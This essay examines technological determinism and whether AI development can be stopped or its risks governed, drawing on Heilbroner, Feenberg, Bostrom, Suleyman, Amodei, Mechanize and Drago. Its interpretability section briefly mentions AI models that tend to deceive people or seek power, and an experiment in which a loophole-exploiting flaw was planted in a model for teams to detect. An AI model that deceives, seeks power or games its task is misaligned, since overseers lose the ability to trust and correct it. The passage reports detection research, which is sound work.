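# Technological Determinism and the Governability of Risk in Arguments about AI Development

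## What technological determinism and the governability of risk mean

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society in ways people cannot choose, or both. Writers have argued over it since 1847, when Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. The argument has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), often alongside the claim that good rules can control the technology's dangers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed both views in April 2025, when he wrote that nobody could stop AI's progress but that people could steer it.

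The two claims are in tension. Governing a dangerous technology usually means making someone do what they would not otherwise have done, such as testing for longer, leaving something out, or waiting. A government that can make a company wait six months for a safety test has delayed the technology by six months, and it is fair to ask why it could not delay it by six years. If the answer is that rivals would overtake the company in the meantime, the same rivals may be a reason the government will not secure even a six-month delay. There may be good replies, but they depend on exactly what the speaker thinks is inevitable and on what governing a risk involves.

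### Two theses under one name

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel writes in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (*Human Affairs*, 2020) that technological determinism contains two assumptions. The first is that technology develops according to its own laws, which leave little or no room for human choice. The second is that technology's impact on society is deterministic.

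People tend to hold these two claims together, but neither implies the other. Someone could think that steam power brings factory discipline to every country that adopts it, but that a country can choose not to adopt it. Someone else could think that the steam engine was inevitable, but that Parliament could decide the length of the working day. The view that development is inevitable but risk is manageable (the combined view, for short) is of the second kind. Its holders accept that technology develops autonomously, but deny that its effects, or at least the harmful ones, are fixed.

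In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) divided Marx's remark in the same way. He asked whether anyone can explain why technology evolves in the sequence it does, and exactly how a way of producing things shapes the relations between the people who produce them.

He believed that technology advances in a single sequence, so no society gets to the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or to nuclear power without electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Inventions rarely leap far ahead of what came before; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. And many scientists, he thought, would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He attributed the sequence to two constraints. People cannot build what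 they do not understand or what their other industries cannot supply. Hero of Alexandria made a toy steam engine in antiquity, but many centuries later Watt and Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder.

Heilbroner claimed only a prima facie case that technology develops in a fixed sequence. The order of the steps may be fixed without any society being bound to take them. Simultaneous discovery suggests that if one inventor had given up, another would have made the same discovery. But the examples come from fields in which several people were already trying, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a society decides not to try. Heilbroner himself limited the sequence to societies that want to originate and apply such technology, and added that rewards and policy influence where technology advances. The system of interchangeable parts, for example, appeared first in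 France and then independently in England, but took root in neither country. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive.

Heilbroner was even more cautious about technology's effects. A steam-mill needs semi-skilled or unskilled workers who come to the factory and keep its hours, and it needs managers to supervise them, so it does partly determine how work is organised. But the Soviet Union had a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had written of the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He eventually adopted a position he called "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from William James, which holds that technology strongly influences the organisation of work but has much less influence on politics. He was sure that the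 computer would lead to a society with technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to guess whether that society would have capitalists or commissars.

On the last page of the essay, Heilbroner comes close to the combined view. He expected technical change to continue undiminished and very likely to accelerate, and he thought determinism would remain a problem until societies gained far more public control over technology. In his account, technology's apparent autonomy belongs to a particular period, when markets and science have released the forces of change but the institutions for guiding them are still rudimentary. If he is right, that autonomy comes more from a lack of institutions than from the machines themselves, and there is no particular reason to think it permanent.

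### Which kind of determinism excludes choice

Some uses of the word "determinism" have little to do with necessity. In a chapter of Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of the word. In the *nomological* sense, technology causes social practices in a law-like way. In the *normative* sense, efficiency and productivity have become standards in their own right, which people apply without reference to politics or ethics. In the *unintended consequences* sense, nobody can foresee what a technology will do.

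Only nomological determinism excludes choice. People who judge everything by efficiency could use another standard, and people who build something without foreseeing the results were still free not to build it. Bimber similarly concludes that, of the three senses, only the nomological is both technological and deterministic, and only if "technology" means artefacts alone. Anyone who counts production processes as technology already includes social factors in the explanation. He used the dispute about Marx as his test case and, according to the review *Does Technology Drive History?* on the blog The Frailest Thing, concluded that a theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible. Historians of technology mostly agree. According to the publisher's summary of Smith's volume, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find social products that are open to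 democratic control.

This does not refute the claim that AI development is inevitable, though. Someone can think that nobody can stop AI without believing in a law by which machines determine how societies develop. They can point to rivalry between companies and between countries, a social cause that can be very hard to resist.

### Feenberg's table

In his lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) sorts theories of technology by two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral, serving whatever ends people choose, or already has ends built into it. The second is whether it is autonomous or humanly controlled. People invent technology in either case, but Feenberg calls it autonomous if they are merely following laws internal to the technology and are not free to decide the next step.

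| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Feenberg uses the word "determinism" for only one of four views of technology. It is the usually optimistic belief, which he finds in Marx and in post-war modernisation theory, that technology advances by itself to serve basic human needs and that people must adapt to it. Instrumentalism is the everyday view that technology is a tool, as in the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Substantivists, most famously Martin Heidegger, think technology is more like a religion than like money, because adopting it means adopting a whole way of life dedicated to efficiency and power. Feenberg's own position is critical theory. He agrees with the substantivists that technology carries values, but thinks that different designs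 carry different values and that people could choose among them democratically. He points out that a century ago people also believed the economy obeyed inflexible laws.

The combined view is determinist about development, because it holds that the next step is not up to anyone, and instrumentalist about use, because it holds that people decide what to do with the tool once they have it. These answers are logically compatible, but the view does not fit in any one cell of Feenberg's table, which allows only a single answer for both.

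The line between determinism and instrumentalism is hard to draw. In the instrumentalist sense, control means a user's control over a finished tool. But people who call for AI safety often want developers to test a model before releasing it, train it to refuse certain requests, or leave out some ability. Those are decisions about the next step in the technology. Anyone who thinks developers can be made to do these things has given up determinism for at least those features, and needs to explain which parts of development are fixed and which are not.

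The instrumentalist half also has a problem, which Feenberg illustrates with Meiji Japan. In the late nineteenth century, the Japanese government set out to adopt Western technology to gain power while keeping traditional values, but the technology soon seemed to be undermining those values. Feenberg says it is still disputed whether it really did, because Japan has a somewhat distinctive society on a largely Western technical base.

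### Co-evolution, and the debate about AI

Van de Poel adds a *co-evolutionary* perspective, which Feenberg's columns leave out. It sits between the view of technology as an autonomous force and the view of it as a human product. On this perspective, neither technology nor society determines the other. Its adherents stress that some aspects of a technology are very hard to change, for reasons that are at least partly social, such as organisational complexity, economic interest and power. They also stress that new technologies have consequences that surprise even people who planned carefully.

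Van de Poel finds all three perspectives in the debate about AI. Optimists and pessimists both see AI as an autonomous force. The optimists say that AI is inescapable and that their country must spend heavily or fall behind its competitors. Van de Poel observes that this argument helps bring about what it predicts. He counts Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, among the pessimists. He credits them with an early warning, but with relatively few insights into how to develop AI better.

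He thinks the human-product perspective has done more in this respect. His example is the expert group that gave the European Commission four principles for AI in 2019: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. But he sees two blind spots in this perspective. The first is that control may be much harder than its adherents hope, because AI could bring an advantage in trade and war, and some governments care much less than others about developing it responsibly. The second is that systems that learn from their surroundings can behave in ways nobody predicted.

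He recommends introducing AI gradually, through small, supervised trials that people can learn from before going further, as they do with new drugs. He grants that this may sound idealistic. Somebody would need the power to keep a system small until the trial is over, and the rivalry he has just described is a reason to doubt that anybody has it. He prefers the co-evolutionary perspective partly because he thinks it is the better description, though he admits that this is hard to demonstrate. It is hard because "some aspects are hard to change" fits almost any history, and the argument about AI is over which aspects those are.

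### What exactly is inevitable

Van de Poel also collects the stock phrases of determinism: technological progress is inevitable, people will eventually use new technologies anyway, nobody can un-invent them, and everyone will have to adapt. These are different claims, about progress in general, use, going back, and effects, respectively. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* objected to this way of talking as early as 1998, criticizing commentators who spoke "straight-faced about ineluctable forces".

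The inevitability claim, for the purposes of AI, is narrower: a given technology will be developed whatever any person, firm or government decides. A speaker who makes it might still mean any of five things:

- that somebody, at some point, will reach a certain capability;
- that they will reach it by a certain time;
- that a particular company or country will be the one to do it;
- that the technology will take a particular form;
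- that it will have particular effects on society.

An argument for one of these claims is not an argument for the others. If Heilbroner was right that technologies develop in a fixed sequence, that supports the claim that those who keep trying will reach the capability. But he said explicitly that the sequence does not provide a timetable, so a technology that is certain to arrive eventually might arrive in five years or in eighty. Simultaneous invention suggests that who invents a technology often makes little difference to whether it appears, though it may make a great difference to what the inventor then does with it.

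Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 fundamentally different ways to fly and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that invention is not random. They are at least as good a sign that people can be set on a goal while the form a technology takes remains undecided. A technology may also be almost certain to arrive because so many people are working to build it. This differs from fatalism, the view that it will arrive whatever anyone does.

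These are easy to confuse when judging what somebody else has said. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture on AI and jobs. He said everybody agreed that AI and robotics would transform the country and the world, but disagreed about who would benefit and who would be hurt. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) classes this as determinism, a picture of AI as an alien force acting on people from outside. That seems too harsh. Sanders assumed that the effects would be large, but he treated what they would be as undecided, and he proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund public health care. The article is more convincing when it criticises remedies of this kind as "guardrails", adjustments that people make around AI while leaving its design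 to the companies that build it.

### Governing a risk and removing it

Governance covers the rules, institutions and technical safeguards by which people direct how a technology develops and how others use it. Laws and regulators belong here, and so do a company's own release policy and a filter inside a model. Feenberg's standard for human control is high: people control technology if they can determine the next step in its evolution in accordance with their intentions. The governability claim is more modest. It is that rules, institutions and safeguards can keep a technology's risks at an acceptable level. In principle people could manage that without choosing the next step, much as a town can build flood defences without any say over the rain. (The comparison flatters the claim somewhat. AI companies can lobby, relocate and race one another, and rain cannot.)

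"Acceptable" does not specify who must accept the risk, and those who profit from a risk may set the level differently from those who bear it. The word also limits the claim to reducing a risk, which can fall far short of removing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance over fifty years is about 39 per cent. If regulators cut *p* to 0.1 per cent, the fifty-year chance would fall to about 5 per cent. That would be a major success by the ordinary standards of regulation, but whether it is enough depends on the catastrophe, and 5 per cent is a high chance of ending civilisation.

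Unless a technical fix makes the technology harmless, the only way to reduce the risk to zero is not to build it, or to give it up. The inevitability claim rules out not building it, and the further claim that nobody can un-invent a technology rules out giving it up. Anyone who holds the combined view in this form must therefore expect some risk for as long as the technology lasts. A constant yearly risk, however small, adds up towards certainty in the long run. The governability claim can hold for such a danger only if safeguards improve fast enough to keep reducing the yearly risk, or if the dangerous period ends.

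## The view that AI development cannot be stopped but its risks can be managed

People who hold the combined view usually treat much less of the future as fixed than the word "inevitable" suggests. The most careful statement of what they treat as fixed is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could give them.

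A capability is something people can do, such as flying or curing malaria, and several different technologies might provide it. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, leaves out the words "important basic", so its version implies that people will eventually obtain every capability that physics allows. That can hardly be right, because there are far more conceivable devices than anyone will have the time or material to build.

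Bostrom compares the set of basic capabilities that technology could provide to a large box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where researchers pour the sand determines which parts of the box fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills. Researchers may find an indirect route to a neglected capability, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who hopes to ban advanced AI, because governments can watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres much more easily than thousands of people with ordinary computers.

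Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science continues elsewhere, as would happen under a permanent and successful ban on advanced AI. Comparing technological development to sand filling a box makes such a ban look stranger than it is, because people, unlike sand, sometimes have reasons to leave a corner empty. Bostrom also offers a weaker version of the conjecture, which says that people will obtain most of the important capabilities. Someone who accepts only that version can still think AI will be an exception.

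Even the strong version of the conjecture sets no dates. It allows that funding one field rather than another brings some capabilities sooner, and it does not imply that anyone will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom says the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, individual choices and luck. He also thinks someone could accept his general picture and still believe that, if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution. This determinism is much looser than Heilbroner's single sequence from hand-mill to steam-mill. It also does not guarantee survival. The conjecture is conditional on research continuing, so a catastrophe that ended all research would not disprove it.

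### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a ban completely. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, since a little cheating does only a little damage. But a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

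He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology this means working hard on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it means having defences in place before many countries can attack, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

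The forum post *Differential technological development* reproduces a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field. Scientists make the familiar objection that cuts are futile because somebody somewhere will do the work anyway. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, funding can still change when the technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, all of which matter.

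He also noticed that scientists almost never make this complaint about an increase in funding, even though the extra money is also wasted if others would do the same work anyway. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that the complaint makes some sense for a single country. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit *B* to the country that develops it and a larger harm *H* to the world as a whole. A government that is sure the harm will happen anyway chooses between −*H* if it abstains and *B* − *H* if it develops the technology, so it develops the technology even if it cares about everyone.

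That reasoning requires the government's decision to have no effect on the harm. If joining in raises the probability of the harm by *q*, the expected harm rises by *qH*, and a government that cares about everyone should abstain whenever *q* is greater than *B*/*H*. When the harm is a hundred times the benefit, one extra percentage point of risk cancels the gain, so a government that slightly underestimates its effect on the risk can make the wrong decision.

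Differential development does not always recommend caution about AI. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, among the technologies to speed up. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point whatever happened, and that a superintelligence could help with the other dangers, nanotechnology included. The advice depends on which technology someone expects to protect against which. It also needs somebody to carry it out. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes the problem of AI alignment as one of bringing a liberal society's values and institutions, and crucially its market, into line with the strategy. A market rewards protective technology only if somebody will pay for it. (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more basically that the strategy takes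 technological determinism for granted.)

In Bostrom's version of the governability claim, people may be able to manage the risks, but only with institutions that many of them would dislike. In his 2002 paper he wrote that, in an extreme case, a coalition might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a dangerous technology, in order to delay the technology until defences were ready. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers the possibility that there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default. Avoiding that devastation would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist now.

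### Suleyman and OpenAI

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, with the writer Michael Bhaskar, argues from history that useful technologies spread because they get cheaper, more people want them, and more people learn to make them. Suleyman treats this as the default and nuclear weapons as a partial exception, which he attributes to their cost and difficulty as well as to treaties. He thinks AI and synthetic biology fit the default much better, because the knowledge spreads easily and the motives for pursuing it are strong: national rivalry, profit, the scientific habit of publishing, and researchers' ambition to be first.

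He nevertheless argues that containment must be possible. By containment he means a broad ability to control and limit technologies and, if necessary, to shut them down. He bases this conclusion on a dilemma. Letting powerful technologies spread freely could lead to catastrophe, while preventing every misuse could require a surveillance state. Renouncing new technology would bring stagnation, which he thinks ageing and indebted societies could not bear for long. These dangers are a good reason to look for another way, but they are not evidence that one exists.

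Suleyman's evidence that the risks can be managed has to come from his ten proposals, which include a very large programme of technical safety research, outside audits, treaties, and pressure on the choke points in the supply of advanced chips. He does not think any of them would be enough alone, and he presents the choke points as a way to buy time. His proposals are consistent with his claim that technologies spread by default, if that means only that they spread when nobody makes an unusual effort to prevent it. But then he has not shown that AI cannot be stopped, only that stopping it would be very unusual.

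OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a similar case in a short post in May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*. They argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be difficult and risky. They said its potential benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying to build it. They thought that stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might not work.

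In the same post they suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. They also wanted an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the largest projects. An inspectorate that could enforce slow growth worldwide would already have much of what it needed to enforce a halt. The most likely reply is that companies and governments might accept a slowdown but would never accept a halt. That is plausible, but it makes the obstacle people's willingness to accept a limit, which can change after an accident.

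### Steering the bus

Amodei's remark about steering AI comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), where he compared AI to a bus. He drew much the same distinction as Bostrom. He called progress in the underlying technology "inexorable" but thought people could change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how AI reaches society.

Most of the essay is about one way of steering AI development: interpretability, which is research into what happens inside an AI model. A model's developers set the conditions for its training but cannot explain in detail why it produces a particular answer. Before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, Amodei wants a test like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developing the test first would be differential technological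 development, though he does not use the phrase.

His evidence that such a scan is feasible is encouraging but early. Researchers at Anthropic found more than 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Finding a planted flaw is much easier than finding an unintended one in a model that may be able to hide it.

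Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, as soon as 2026 or 2027. He proposed more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on the export of chips to China. He thought well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability work.

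The buffer may be too short. If powerful AI were due in 2027, a two-year delay would push it to 2029, but the scan would not be ready until 2030, five years from April 2025, even if everyone spent the whole lead on it. This comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who was giving the earliest dates for powerful AI rather than the most likely ones. Anthropic was also aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and partial progress would help. But the calculation shows how much the combined view can depend on a year or two. Amodei wrote that if the United States and China reached powerful AI together, geopolitical incentives would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

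### Why Amodei thinks nobody can stop

The April essay says little about why the forces behind AI are too strong to stop. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives the argument and concludes that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable".

He writes that powerful AI almost emerges by itself, given the right combination of data and computing power. He thinks its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, and arguably once they had learned to control fire. Scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document, are some evidence that the recipe is simple. They show that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. If the recipe is this simple, a few conscientious scientists could not keep it secret. But even if powerful AI is inevitable, building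 it isn't necessarily urgent and could presumably wait another few decades. One of the ingredients could also be hard to get, even if the recipe is simple.

Amodei next considers a company that decides not to build powerful AI. He says others will build it nearly as fast, which is hard to dispute in a field with several strong competitors. This gives a cautious company a reason to stay in the race, since leaving would cause only a short delay and would give up whatever influence the company had over the result. It does not give anyone a reason to oppose a rule that binds all the companies at once.

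He therefore supposes that every company in the democratic world stops or slows down, by agreement or because governments order it. Authoritarian countries would keep going. He seems to accept here, at least for the sake of argument, that democracies could stop their own companies. He objects that doing so would be a terrible mistake, because he fears that authoritarian states with the best AI would subjugate other countries.

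The only remaining possibility is to get the authoritarian states to stop too. Amodei does not see how anyone could persuade them, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce an agreement. The argument depends mostly on the claim about enforcement. The earlier steps show that no company, and perhaps no country, can stop AI alone, but they rule out all of them stopping it together only if enforcement is impossible. Unlike the simplicity of the recipe, enforcement depends on inspectors, treaties and methods of verification, which people can improve.

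He is far less deterministic about what happens after powerful AI arrives. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He also rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because neat theoretical stories about AI behaviour often turn out to be wrong. His own account of AI's arrival is also a neat story, but he would probably reply that the evidence for it is different, since AI's abilities have risen steadily for a decade and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems taking over. That reply is fair, but companies were spending heavily to improve AI during that decade, so the record does not show how fast AI would improve without that spending.

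### Buying time with chips

Amodei does see a way to achieve what he calls a slight moderation in AI development. Democracies would slow autocracies down by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, then use the extra time to build powerful AI more carefully while still comfortably winning. Industry standards and regulation would restrain the race between the democracies' own companies. He does not think the delay can last more than a few years, because China is determined to build its own chip industry and will eventually succeed. By September 2026 he had gone further than a slight moderation and was calling for the industry to pace its progress.

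The plan relies on the fact that the most advanced AI needs chips that only very large and specialised plants can produce. This makes such AI easier to govern than a pathogen that someone can grow in a small laboratory. Bostrom's 2002 argument that watertight bans would be exceedingly difficult was about technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Amodei says that export controls are simple and appear mostly to work.

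But if controls on chips can hold back a determined state for several years, then some enforcement mechanism exists, and the last step of his argument is too strong. He could reply that a temporary blockade by one side is much easier than a permanent agreement between both. The United States does not need China's consent to withhold chips, whereas a halt would require each country to trust that the other had stopped. This is a good reply, but it no longer rules out a halt. Whether one is possible would depend on how long the controls last and how well each side can check on the other.

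Amodei recommends that domestic regulation start with limited rules that help people find out how great the danger is. He worries that heavier regulation will provoke a backlash or miss its target, since Anthropic has found even its own voluntary rules too rigid. He also rejects the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal, made in 2000, to relinquish whole areas of technology. But he thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, if evidence of imminent and concrete danger appears. He cites two signs that governance can work: the first AI safety laws, and some companies' willingness to bear real commercial costs to stop their models helping bioterrorists. These signs are modest, but they show that developers can leave something out of a product even while they compete.

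The greatest difficulty for his view comes from his own essay. He writes that American policymakers have largely rejected export controls and judicious regulation, both of which he considers common sense. He adds that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraints on it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reported on the essay in January 2026, called this the bleakest passage.

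The prize explains why nobody will stop, but it also explains why governments reject much milder measures. Amodei can accept the first conclusion without the second because some measures sacrifice far less of the prize than others. A halt would give up all of it, while a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests would give up very little, so a government could well find the votes for the law but never for the halt. However, the rules that sacrifice the least may also reduce the risk the least. Formal models of AI races address how much of the prize competitors will give up for safety, and this version of the combined view depends more on the answer than on any argument about transistors or fire.

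### What is fixed and what is open

Bostrom, Suleyman, OpenAI's leaders and Amodei agree fairly well on what people can still decide. They disagree about how firmly the rest is fixed.

| Item | Status | What its holders add |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reaches the capability eventually | Fixed, provided that research continues | Bostrom offers this as a conjecture. Suleyman treats the spread of technology as a default. Amodei thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable long ago. |
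| When they reach it | Open within limits | Bostrom gives no date. OpenAI's leaders suggested a cap on the yearly rate of improvement. Amodei allows a delay of a few years at most. |
| Who reaches it first | Open | Amodei wants chip controls to keep democracies ahead. |
| The order and form in which it arrives | Open | Bostrom wants defences before weapons. Amodei wants interpretability before very powerful AI. |
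| What it does to society | Open | Bostrom thinks safety may require far stronger policing and global governance. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. |

The combined view is hardest to defend on timing. All of its holders want more time for safety, and each has to explain why people can gain that much time but no more. A few years could be enough for a method like interpretability if it is nearly ready, but not for one that needs decades, and nobody yet knows which kind the most powerful systems will require.

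## The view that neither development nor its consequences can be controlled

Some determinists think that Amodei and Bostrom treat far too much as undecided, and that people have little more control over how a technology affects them than over whether it arrives. The founders of the AI company Mechanize think this is good, while the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, who both published their main works on technology in 1954, thought it close to a disaster.

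### The stream and the valley floor

Mechanize makes simulated tasks for training AI models, and says in *How to fully automate software engineering* that its goal is to speed up progress towards a fully automated economy. In October 2025 its founders argued in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that the course of civilisation is already fixed, at least to a first approximation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the captain of a ship, as people like to imagine it. They argue that people can put barriers in the stream's way by banning some technologies and pushing others, but that the water will still reach the valley floor.

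Barnett and colleagues give two reasons. The first is physical and much the same as Heilbroner's sequence. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Like Heilbroner, they point to inventors who reached the same result independently, and they add that whole civilisations do this too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

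The second, economic reason is that once a step becomes possible, somebody gains by taking it. According to one estimate based on the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

This argument depends almost entirely on incentives. Physical limits explain why nobody trained GPT-4 in 1990, but training it in 2022 also required a company that wanted it and investors who would pay for it. Even the chips existed only because customers had been buying them. The incentives may be overwhelming, but they depend partly on laws, taxes and what competitors are doing, so they can change, whereas telescopes could not have been invented before lenses.

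Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have rejected some technologies. They say the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power because coal and gas could generate electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They discount the apparent counterexample of human cloning because it has been feasible for only about one generation and, they think, would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

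They think AI is a technology of this kind, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused to use such machines would soon fall far behind. They also reject the hope that companies will build only AI that assists workers. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They therefore expect that, in the long run, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them.

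This conclusion is weaker than the comparison to a stream suggests. Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and they put no limit on how long a delay could last. A thirty-year delay would be consistent with their view that development ends up in the same place regardless, and it would give people far more time to make AI safe than Amodei asks for.

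The hopeful part of the essay is much shorter. It says full automation could bring cures that greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. It says people should welcome this, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. But nothing in the argument for inevitability supports the optimism, because an outcome can be inevitable without being good.

Barnett was less optimistic earlier in 2025. In an article that Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*, he guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize answers, in a passage Drago also quotes, that governments already redistribute a great deal of income and will share the wealth from automation widely enough for most people to live well. That could happen, but redistribution is a policy, so the hopeful version of the view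 depends on people setting the right taxes, even though its premise is that people do not steer their civilisation.

### Llamas and solar panels

Luke Drago is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users. He named Mechanize's position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved or damned. He thinks the position appeals to people in the AI industry because it lets them speed up a harmful technology and feel blameless.

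Drago takes his best historical example from the Aztecs, the civilisation that Barnett and colleagues chose. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs rather than pull carts.

This shows that a society can know about a useful invention and leave it largely unused for centuries. It does not refute the narrower rule about quick and overwhelming advantages, because a wheelbarrow is unlikely to give a society that kind of advantage over its neighbours. A determinist could also reply that the wheel was eventually adopted, since cars are now common in Mexico City. Drago says that repeatedly extending the deadline in this way makes the claim unfalsifiable. He makes the same complaint about "decisive"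 advantages, because if people give up a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantage can't have been decisive. Barnett and colleagues don't say in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be, which could answer this objection.

Drago's argument about energy is a stronger objection. Barnett and colleagues say that people can refuse nuclear power because they have alternatives, and treat the existence of alternatives as a fact about the technology. But fossil fuels had no good alternative for a long time. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it became cheap partly because manufacturers learned from making more of it. Whether a technology has alternatives can therefore depend on what people paid for twenty years earlier. However, the change took decades, and people still burn a great deal of coal and oil. Drago says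 that the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change gave people time to switch, and that AI may not allow such a gap.

He wants people to do for AI what they did for energy. His alternatives include powerful AI for narrow scientific problems and personal models that people own and use to compete in the economy. He expects these to improve quickly because they would have more customers than full automation, and thinks developers should start now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend. He admits that he can't guarantee success. Automated systems would also improve with use, and his evidence that they lagged behind assistants came from the weak agents of 2025, so it has dated quickly. He has shown that people could try to build a substitute for full automation, but not that it would hold its own against a robot that cleans the room by itself. (He sells one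 of the alternatives, just as Barnett and colleagues sell the means of automation.)

Drago also asks why anyone would need to recruit engineers for something inevitable. Someone can consistently believe that a technology is inevitable and recruit engineers to make it arrive sooner. But recruiting them for that reason means that Barnett and colleagues expect their own work to affect when the technology arrives. Drago adds that very few people can advance the most capable AI, and cites reports of offers of more than a billion dollars to a single researcher. If so, those few people could also delay it by refusing to do the work.

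### A determinist who expects worse

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much more determinism than Drago, and worries about the future Mechanize describes for that reason. Keller thinks the way a society produces things explains much of what it is like. Rice needs shared irrigation, which takes a lot of coordination, while wheat suits family farms. Ploughing rewards physical strength, whereas farming with hoes let women do more valuable work and produced less patriarchal societies. Governments funded by natural resources tend to look after those resources better than they look after their people.

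If this is right, full automation is alarming, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour loses one of its main reasons to treat them well, and the citizens lose much of their power to demand good treatment. Keller shares Barnett and colleagues' premise that economic forces shape society but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where those forces lead. The reply shows that determinism alone does not support optimism.

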